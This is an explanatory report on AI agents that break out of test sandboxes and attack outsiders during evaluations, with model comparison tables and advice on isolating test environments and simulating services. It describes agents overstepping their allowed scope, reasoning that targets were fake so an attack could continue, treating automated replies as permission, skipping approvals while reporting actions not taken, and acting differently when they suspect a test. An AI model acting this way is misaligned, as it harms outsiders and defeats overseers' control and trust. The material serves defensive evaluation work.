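Three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends partly on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between what the models said and what they did in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but little or none in the others.

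For at least these three models, a model's statement before the test that it would not attack an outsider would be poor evidence of what it would do several hours into a difficult task.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", which is similar to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. A common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects also have one. Mythos 5 also argued that dates in 2026 must be fake, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026.

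Every bad argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the attack continue. If these were careless mistakes, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. Lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern either, because less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments.

### Comparing models

Both organisations also built simulated tests to measure how common the behaviour was. In Anthropic's hacking test, the only solution lay outside the scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting a malicious file or breaking into an outsider's system. A second Anthropic test used ordinary coding and data tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox.

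AISI's test had 100 scenarios. In each one, the agent was stuck on a difficult hacking task after many failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking task (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave the sandbox in a coding task (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
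|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
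| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | Not tested | 32% |

Mythos 5.1 scored 33% in Anthropic's hacking test and 0.3% in AISI's. Anthropic's figure is higher partly because it includes earlier steps, such as faking an identity, while AISI's covers only the last stage of an attack. The model that ran Anthropic's simulation also tried to draw out bad behaviour. Neither figure is the probability that Mythos 5.1 would attack someone during a real test.

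The figures don't show steady improvement either. In Anthropic's hacking test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Among the three OpenAI models, the rate rose with each release. The coding results also suggest that the problem affects buyers as well as security testers, since several models often tried to leave the sandbox on tasks unrelated to hacking.

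A low rate may also reflect practical obstacles more than restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave for not completing an attack was practical obstacles. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 gave the same main reason, and in one run Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't get an email account or open a GitHub account. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such obstacles may partly explain why more capable models attacked more often. Opus 4.8's rate is probably also an underestimate, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

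### A model that asks for permission

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's model more closely. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target uses. In simulations, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra sometimes submitted harmless contributions first and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

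Unlike the two earlier models, Astra often asked for permission. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it out of scope, it asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. But there was no operator, and the harness answered every question with a standard message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

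The harness is partly responsible for this. Testers should want an agent to ask before contacting an outsider, and the harness could have answered no. According to Souly and colleagues, automated replies like this one are a standard choice in agent testing, so other testers may be giving the same answer without realising it.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its alignment tests show Astra to be less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's claim covers all its alignment tests, while AISI studied one kind of difficult situation. AISI's result is more relevant to someone who plans to run long hacking tasks. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

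AISI's figures for Astra have a serious weakness. In the later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could get hurt. But it also found signs of fakery that weren't there, once calling a 64-character string synthetic because it had counted only 63 characters. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

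### What instructions can do

The easiest way to improve an agent's behaviour is to state the limits clearly. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt to tell the agent that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra had behaved worst, the most severe attacks then occurred in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. That is a large effect, but 8% is still far too high for a test that can reach real people.

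Anthropic tried reminding Mythos 5 of its scope when it was already close to a harmful action. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time right after a reminder, 55% of the time if it had taken one more turn since, and 40% of the time after three turns.

Instructions at the start of a run can still help, since the sentence given to Astra was part of its original task. It may be easier to keep an agent from starting a course of action than to stop it partway, although these experiments used different models and set-ups. A tester who relies on a reminder during a run should probably repeat it.

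Telling the agent that it may stop also helps. Anthropic replayed the research model's incident after telling the model that, if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the run without penalty by giving a valid reason. In every run, the model abandoned the task within four turns of its target disappearing. When Anthropic gave the same instruction but started the replay later, with the model already considering whether the internet was real, the model abandoned the task within ten turns in only 40% of runs.

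The largest reported improvement still comes from OpenAI's preliminary experiments with the Codex set-up, which could cut attacks outside the task to less than 1% of the original rate. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so a tester who copied only the instructions might get a smaller benefit.

Even a hundredfold reduction in out-of-scope runs may not be enough. If one run in 100 would otherwise go out of scope, a series of 10,000 would include about 100 such runs. The reduction would still leave about one, which is enough to harm an outsider.

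Some restrictions will hide what a model can do, especially instructions to avoid hacking altogether. But an instruction about which systems to attack shouldn't stop an agent from using its full skill on the permitted ones. If an agent can pass only by attacking a system outside the test, its score isn't a fair measure of the intended task anyway.

### Better training, or better recognition of tests?

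The newest models look much safer in tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape in controlled testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The dispute is over how much such improvement would carry over to situations the model doesn't recognise as a test of its behaviour.

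There is good evidence that training matters. Anthropic built deliberately impossible training tasks and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. To measure their effect, it resumed the model's training from a halfway point with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

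Flawed training tasks can have the opposite effect, as an example from OpenAI suggests. On a practice social media site, an agent in training had to publish a post with a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

Anthropic found further evidence in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic still hasn't found a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. Biased reasoning appeared in that model's training but did not become more common as training went on.

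There is also strong evidence that newer models recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test (a test of its conduct rather than its skill) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models considered this much more often, and models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one test.

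A model may behave worse when it suspects that a test is simulated. In Anthropic's hacking simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they stated that the environment was simulated. A model may attack more freely if it thinks its targets are fake, but it may hold back if it thinks its conduct is being judged. A simulated test can therefore make a model look worse or better than it would in a real environment.

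Replays of the real incidents avoid part of this problem, because most of what the model reads came from real systems. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its PyPI plan, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 100%. This suggests that the newer models really are more careful in some situations. But when Anthropic replayed the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined.

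Training has probably made a real difference, but nobody can yet say how much of the improvement depends on agents recognising that they are being tested. Testers should plan for the possibility that a lot of it does. An ordinary capability test with a connection left open by mistake isn't designed to judge the agent's conduct, so the agent has less reason to suspect that its conduct is being judged. If it behaves well only when it suspects this, it may not behave well in the kind of test that caused most of the 2026 incidents.

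### What a tester can infer from good behaviour

A test in which an agent never misbehaves puts only a rough upper limit on the risk. If something never happens in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of AISI's test, so its rate in those scenarios could be as high as about 1%. The real uncertainty is larger, because AISI ran the same 100 scenarios three times each, so the runs were not fully independent. To show that a model's rate was below one in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's first review, a tester would need about 70,000 independent runs with no cases.

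Good results also apply only to situations like the ones tested. Before its incidents came to light, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and its pre-release tests had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's simulated coding tasks. But in an external test, a partner saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside, which Anthropic rates as a low-severity incident.

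Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model says its environment is simulated, because models said the same thing while attacking real people. A tester can reasonably use bad results to choose between models or to decide which ones need the tightest isolation. A good result doesn't justify giving an agent a connection that the test doesn't need.

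When an agent does not get outside the test, the tester can learn more by checking why. If the agent found a way to reach an outsider but declined to use it because it was out of scope, that is some evidence of restraint. An agent that never found a way out, or tried to open an account and failed, may behave very differently in a test where getting out is easier.

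## How should a test environment be isolated?

The environment has to keep an agent inside a test, because a tester can't count on the agent to stay there. A good environment has several barriers, so that one mistake or undiscovered flaw doesn't expose outsiders. Before its incidents, Anthropic had relied largely on a single barrier, the configuration of the environment, and in Irregular's case the configuration was wrong.

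Most of the published advice is a few months old. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, lists practices the company asks of every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. OpenAI set out a new architecture for its research computers in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on October 1, after working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On November 12 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which is mainly for the senior staff who authorise such tests.

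This advice is voluntary, although Anthropic can presumably withhold a model from an evaluator that ignores its list. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but that good practice could later inform formal standards.

### Containers and virtual machines

The innermost barrier separates the code an agent runs from the computer it runs on. Many testers use a container, which gives a program its own files and hides the rest of the machine from it. But containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let an agent escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the real machine, and an agent would normally need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to break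 out.

Containers also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a developer in a hurry giving one access to the machine's files or to the interface that controls the other containers. The o1 model used an exposed interface of this kind in 2024.

The NCSC considers containers alone generally too weak to be a strong security boundary. It recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges that the program doesn't need. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code. Anthropic asks outside evaluators for a "hardened sandbox" without specifying which kind, so a carefully configured container could meet its requirement. Recent measurements show that the NCSC's advice is safer.

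### How well containers hold

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models can break out of a faulty container. In each of the 18 tasks in its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, the agent starts inside a container with a known weakness and has to read a flag stored outside it. The weaknesses include configuration mistakes and flaws in the kernel or the software that runs containers. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

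The researchers gave each model five attempts at each task. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in about half (the paper gives both 49% and 56%). Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, escaped in 18% of its attempts. The large models did best on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour, most of which involved configuration mistakes. None solved any task in the two hardest groups.

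That changed within months, when Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. It succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts, or about 84%. In all 14 failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent had crashed it early in the attempt. A crash is hardly evidence that the container was strong, though it does end the run and attract attention.

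Part of the improvement may come from larger token budgets. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, 40 times as many as the original group. Many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose steadily with the number of tokens, so a model that fails to escape with a small budget may well succeed with a larger one.

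The researchers put a weakness in every container, so these figures measure how often agents escape after somebody makes a mistake or forgets an update, not how often a well-kept container fails. The study didn't test hypervisor escapes, so it doesn't show how well virtual machines contain agents. Some of the low scores also reflect reluctance more than inability. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its attempts, but in 92.3% of its failures it stopped trying before its budget ran out.

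Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. That seems right for any agent that can run code. Containers might be safe if they were perfectly configured and updated, but the tester would have to keep them that way through every change.

### Closing the network

An agent that breaks out of its container can do much less harm if the machine it reaches has no route to the outside. The usual rule is to block all outgoing traffic except to named destinations. At least one control has to sit outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator access to a machine can rewrite that machine's firewall.

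OpenAI's July incident is some evidence for this. The company's outbound control stopped an agent that had full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. But the agent still got out, only because the package store offered another route.

OpenAI now puts high-risk workloads behind two separate network controls, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster of computers that runs the sandboxes. It has also added controls to keep a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening new routes.

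A network control can fail because someone leaves it open, as in Irregular's environments, or because an approved destination passes requests on to others. OpenAI's new rules therefore prohibit high-risk workloads from reaching the internet either directly or through another system that has a connection, which is called transitive access.

The sources disagree about how much network access to allow. By default, Anthropic's practices permit one outside connection, to the model's API, which the harness uses to send text to the model and get its replies. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator have to work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. SandboxEscapeBench gave its agents internet access, so an outside evaluator running it on a pre-release Claude model would now need to settle this with Anthropic.

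OpenAI's rules are somewhat looser, allowing high-risk workloads to use a cached internet service, a centrally controlled source of web content, when a particular workflow needs it. This exception calls for some caution because in May agents used an earlier version of the service to create files on Hugging Face with strangers' login tokens. A service that only returns stored pages would be much safer than one that forwards an agent's requests to live sites.

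AISI used to allow internet access as standard in its cyber tests. It has since tightened its controls, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. By October 1, it was ready to resume most of its evaluations.

*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some security experts want to go further and think the models best at hacking may need an air-gapped environment, one with no connection to any outside network. OpenAI could do this for its own models because it has both the models and the computers. An outside evaluator usually can't, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the evaluator has to connect to it. For most outside tests, a single connection to the model is probably the practical minimum.

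### Supporting services

Agents often need things from outside the sandbox, such as software packages, storage or a login system. A service that supplies them can let an agent bypass the network boundary if the service has more access than the agent and acts on the agent's requests, as OpenAI's package store did.

OpenAI mistakenly treated the store as part of the protection even though an agent could also attack it. The company is now isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. In a security programme that began in April, Anthropic retired some shared internal services and required the others to verify each other's identity before communicating.

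The safest option is to provide no package service during the run. A tester can install the packages in the sandbox beforehand and then close the connection. This requires knowing which packages an agent will need, which AISI found hard to predict for long tasks. A tester could instead offer a fixed collection of packages on a server that has no internet access. If a package is missing, the agent gets an error, and the tester can decide later whether to add it. Missing packages may lower some agents' scores slightly, but no run can use the server to fetch anything from outside.

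The same reasoning applies to less obvious services, such as a shared disk or an address lookup system. The Australian guidance recommends threat modelling, or working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For each service, the tester should ask what it can reach, what it will accept from an agent, and what an agent could do with full control of it. The last question matters most because a service may have undiscovered flaws, as Artifactory did.

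### Keeping credentials outside

An agent can't steal a credential that never enters its sandbox. Anthropic asks evaluators to keep API keys, which give access to the model, outside the sandbox. This is easy in a framework such as Inspect, where the harness contacts the model from outside and sends only commands into the sandbox. Other agent products run inside the sandbox and contact the model from there. For these, the tester can put a relay outside the sandbox that adds the key to each approved request.

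A relay keeps the agent from seeing a credential, but the agent can still misuse it if the relay forwards a harmful request. The credential should therefore permit as little as possible. A login for downloading packages, for example, shouldn't allow uploads. OpenAI's agents built their first message board using the shared login exactly as they had received it.

The Australian guidance also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. How long they should last depends on how fast the agent works. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access to a cluster of servers in under 13 hours, so a login that expired after a day might not have slowed them much. A credential that belongs to one run, lasts an hour and must be renewed from outside would give an intruder less time. Investigators could also tell which run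 had used it.

Services have their own credentials, which also need protection. Agents running code on Artifactory could read its key for signing logins, and they used it to forge an administrator's login. Removing the shared password from the sandboxes could not prevent this, because the key was on Artifactory itself.

### Separate runs and clean disposal

If each run has its own virtual machine, credentials and storage, what an agent discovers stays in that run. Marchand and colleagues built their benchmark this way, giving each sandbox its own virtual machine. The separation fails if two runs can write to the same place, even one not meant for messages. OpenAI's agents, for example, wrote messages into folder names. After the July incident, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had been using to communicate.

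Anthropic's list for evaluators has no separate rule about isolating agents from each other. The network rule covers most cases, because agents have little to share when their sandbox connects only to the model. But an evaluator could follow that rule and still run several agents on one disk. To test how agents work together, the tester can put one group inside a common boundary and keep other groups out.

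After each run, the tester should delete the whole environment and start the next run from a clean copy. This removes hidden files, altered settings and any program the agent left behind to regain access later. Short-lived sandboxes are already common in agent testing.

Disposing of a test environment can take a lot of work when runs share equipment. OpenAI's staff wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding a whole cluster along with its database and storage. Separate environments would have reduced most of this work to routine deletion.

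Deleting a test environment does not remove anything outside it. The GitHub accounts that agents opened during AISI's test would have remained after every virtual machine was deleted, so testers also have to revoke credentials and close outside accounts. They should first save the transcripts and other evidence. When OpenAI took the compromised package store offline on July 5, it kept a copy of the storage.

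### Why the layers must be independent

Suppose the sandbox and the outer firewall each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will fail at once 0.01% of the time.

Suppose both barriers trust the same package store, and half of each one's failures happen because an agent has taken over that store. Each barrier still fails 1% of the time, but they now fail together about 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. Even if the store causes only a tenth of each barrier's failures, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often. Testers should therefore look for anything the two barriers share before adding a third.

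A shared service is one such link, and a shared administrator account is another. Two firewalls from the same manufacturer may have the same flaw. A shared assumption can also be a link. In Irregular's environments, the prompt told the models that they had no internet access, and the network was supposed to enforce this. The prompt rested on the same assumption as the network setup and was wrong for the same reason, although it looked like a second precaution.

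OpenAI now argues that every security objective needs several independent controls, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once. It also expects agents to attack the controls. For instance, a monitor that runs on the machine it monitors may fail at the same time as the sandbox.

The arithmetic treats failure as a matter of chance on each run, but a badly configured firewall stays open on every run until someone fixes it, and a persistent agent may look for the gap. The 1% is more realistically read as the share of environments in which a given barrier has a hole. One environment in 10,000 would then have holes in both barriers, but a tester using it could expose outsiders on every run, so each environment still has to be inspected even when it has several layers.

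### Checks before a run

Anthropic wants evaluators to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. Environments change, and OpenAI points out that gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Anthropic's review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

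A basic check is to try contacting an outside address from inside the sandbox. In Irregular's environments, this would probably have revealed the open connection in seconds. It would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, where the direct route was closed, so the tester also has to try each service the sandbox can reach and see whether it will fetch something from outside.

Anthropic then asks evaluators to let the model attack the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration without exploiting them. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People watch closely, internet access is disabled, and the exercise ideally takes place inside a second sandbox. Mythos Preview escaped in an earlier exercise of this kind, which shows why these precautions are necessary.

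The escape test should use the same model as the evaluation and at least as large a budget. SandboxEscapeBench shows that a container that held against Opus 4.5 in late 2025 might not have held against Mythos Preview a few months later. If a model fails to escape in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and an evaluation may include thousands of runs. Anthropic therefore suggests testing at length. Even then, a failure to escape is weak evidence that the container is secure if the model gave up early, as GPT-5.2 often did.

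The tester should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a way out. Marchand and colleagues wrote a script for each task that exploits the planted weakness and retrieves the flag, which shows that a solution exists. They also gave a model the solution and had it complete the task through the normal harness, which shows that an agent's tools are sufficient and that the grader accepts the result.

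A check before the run doesn't remove the pressure on an agent that isn't skilled enough to solve the task. None of the original models solved the hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, although all of those tasks had solutions. An initial check also can't catch a target that disappears during the run, so the harness has to keep checking the target.

### Stating the scope

Anthropic asks evaluators to state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in and out of scope. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

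The claim becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, as in Irregular's environments, but the instruction still applies. The instruction works just as well when the network is closed, so using it has no downside for the tester.

A prompt for a small exercise might permit attacks on two named machines, put every other system out of scope, and tell the agent to stop and report if either machine stops responding. The agent should not have to infer these limits from the scenario, especially if the scenario involves a fictional company whose name might match a real one.

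Clear wording in prompts supplements the other layers. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's results with GPT-6 Astra support this warning, since a sentence about scope made the most severe attacks much rarer but did not eliminate them.

### What an ordinary buyer needs

Anthropic's practices apply to partners who run cyber tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, not to customers using models with safeguards. The Australian guidance is also about cyber testing, so neither may cover an agency's trial of an agent for answering letters.

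The closest official advice for such a buyer covers agents in ordinary use. ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, wrote it with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand. Its recommendations include isolation, strict privilege controls and human approval for high-impact actions, according to dig.watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

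A buyer can do most of this without OpenAI's architecture. It can rent a virtual machine, block outgoing traffic except to the vendor's model, create an account only for the trial, and delete the machine and the account afterwards. But if the vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the buyer can't inspect the sandbox or block its network access. The buyer then has to get a written description of the isolation from the vendor and control the agent's access to the buyer's own systems.

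## Can a test be realistic without live outside services?

A test can be mostly realistic without live outside services. A buyer can learn how well an agent books a trip or answers a letter by connecting it to simulated services, and can save the live ones for a short final trial. The main objection is that many models can tell a simulation from real use and may behave differently in it.

Buyers have good reasons to want live services, because real websites change their layout, payment pages time out, and people write confusing emails. But a live mailbox lets the agent write to strangers, a live card lets it spend money the buyer may not get back, and even a contact form sends a message to a real person. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma for OpenAI's unreleased models: letting a model act on live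 systems could cause the harms the test is supposed to predict. Since its July incident, AISI (2026) has held that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Using fake services makes a test somewhat less realistic, but the buyer can still draw the tasks from real work, and for many questions realistic tasks matter more than live services.

### Services that a language model makes up

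The quickest substitute for live services is a second language model that simulates them. When the agent asks to book a train, the harness passes the request to the second model, which writes the reply a booking site might send, including a confirmation number, without making a real booking. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works this way, with one model, the auditor, playing the user and writing the result of every tool call. AISI used Petri to test GPT-6 Astra's conduct, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports no real-world actions or harm, because the people the model attacked were simulated.

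A tester can set up a rare situation, such as an airline that charges twice and then cancels the flight, by writing a paragraph of text. Simulation is therefore a good way to see how an agent handles events that might never occur in a live trial.

Using a second language model to simulate outside services is a poor way to measure an agent's accuracy. The second model often has no database behind its replies, so it has to keep track of everything the agent has done, and it may sell a seat on a train that it earlier described as full. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for such simulators, cites earlier research in which language models predicted a program's results less accurately as the number of linked changes grew. Changing a trip can involve several linked changes, such as a new date, a refund and a different hotel.

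A simulator is much more realistic when it has real records to work from. Williams and colleagues simulated the tools that OpenAI's staff use with its coding agent. They showed another model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a plain simulator, the model wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a store of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Both endings followed the same real conversation and differed only in the last turn, so a simulator might not stay this convincing through a two-week trial. A buyer could still copy part of the method by giving its simulator last year's booking confirmations and complaints.

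Mismatches between a test and the real product can also hide a fault. The same team tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. It attributes most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product.

### Mock services and stored websites

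A mock service is an ordinary program that accepts the same requests as the real service and answers by fixed rules. It keeps a database, so if the agent takes the last seat, the next request for one fails. The grader can check that database for the booking. Two competing agents also face the same service, which can't be guaranteed when a language model plays the service. A mock service is probably the best substitute for a live one when measuring accuracy.

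According to *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), live services are usually expensive and unstable to test against, but custom-built replacements take a lot of expert labour. A buyer may be able to afford mocks of only the two or three services the agent will use most.

Mock services are also too reliable. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulation, acknowledges that simulated environments can't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real work, and proposes adding failures on purpose. Such failures are worth adding even to a simple test, since Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. For example, a mock payment page could time out on one request in 20 to show whether the agent checks for a charge before paying again.

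If the agent only has to read websites, the tester can save copies of real ones and serve them from inside the sandbox. An agent looking for a fare, for example, has to find it in the clutter of a real page, and the prices are the same in every run. But a saved page can't process a form, log anyone in or show today's fares. It may also contain scripts that send requests to the original site, so the tester still has to block outgoing traffic.

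Stored pages also go out of date. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists changes in website layout as one reason web agents fail, and warns that skills learned in a controlled environment often transfer poorly to live systems. An agent that does well on last spring's copy of an airline's site may fail on the current one.

### Test accounts and live sites

Many booking and payment companies offer business customers a test version of their service, which accepts made-up card numbers and charges nobody. The test version runs the company's own software, so it can reveal problems that a mock would miss, such as a date format the agent gets wrong. It usually can't show real availability or how the company's staff handle a complaint.

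A test account needs an outgoing connection, and the test version of a service may share a login or an address with the real one. The tester should give the agent a credential that works only on the test version. The tester should also ask the company whether test bookings send real confirmation emails, because an invented traveller's email address might belong to a real person.

An approved list of live addresses lets the agent use real websites, which shows whether it copes with current layouts, prices and outages. The risk depends on what the listed sites accept from visitors. A timetable page accepts almost no input, but a review site publishes whatever the agent types, and some sites will even run a visitor's code. In an AISI hacking test that was faulty and impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI reports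 that the attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. If a service like that were on the approved list, the agent would have a second computer outside the sandbox.

The tester can reduce this risk with a relay that fetches pages but refuses to submit forms. The agent's search terms can still reveal private data, as the *MosaicLeaks* experiments showed, so the test should use fictional travellers even on real websites.

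### A person who approves each action

The most realistic option is to give the agent live accounts but hold each consequential action until a person approves it. These actions include sending a message, spending money, cancelling a booking, opening an account and sharing someone's personal details. Only this kind of test shows how real hotels and colleagues respond to the agent. It can't show what would happen if nobody checked the agent's actions, because the reviewer blocks the worst ones before they take effect. The test is also slow, so testers can run it only a few times.

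The harness has to enforce the approval, since telling the agent to ask first may not work. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran long, realistic simulations in which Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes skipped approval steps and reported actions it had not performed. The approval system should therefore hold the payment credential so that the agent can't use it alone. The approver must also be a person who can refuse, given how often GPT-6 Astra took an automatic reply as permission.

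Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 400 consequential actions, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer misses one wrong action in ten. On average, two wrong actions will get through. If the reviewer gets tired and misses half, ten will. A live trial should therefore involve few enough actions for someone to read each one properly, and as many of them as possible should be reversible.

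### Can the agent tell?

Any substitute for a live service has the weakness that the agent may recognise it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own past runs, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. The test's format, such as an exam-style question, often gave it away.

Newer models also raise the possibility unprompted, as the pre-release Mythos 5.2 did in 96% of cases in the test that AISI reported in December. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

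The best evidence that a test can be realistic without live outside services is AISI's own work from April. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran the tasks again in a simulation built on Petri, with instructions and tools modelled closely on Claude Code's. They then showed models one real run and one simulated run and asked which came from a test. Most of the models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

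These results are compatible. A model can consider that it might be in a test without being able to tell whether it is, and AISI's December figure comes from a much newer model. The task also matters. In the April study, models still recognised the simulation when the task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment, such as a tool reply that looks fake, from clues in the task itself. A better simulation removes clues in the environment but doesn't make a strange task more realistic.

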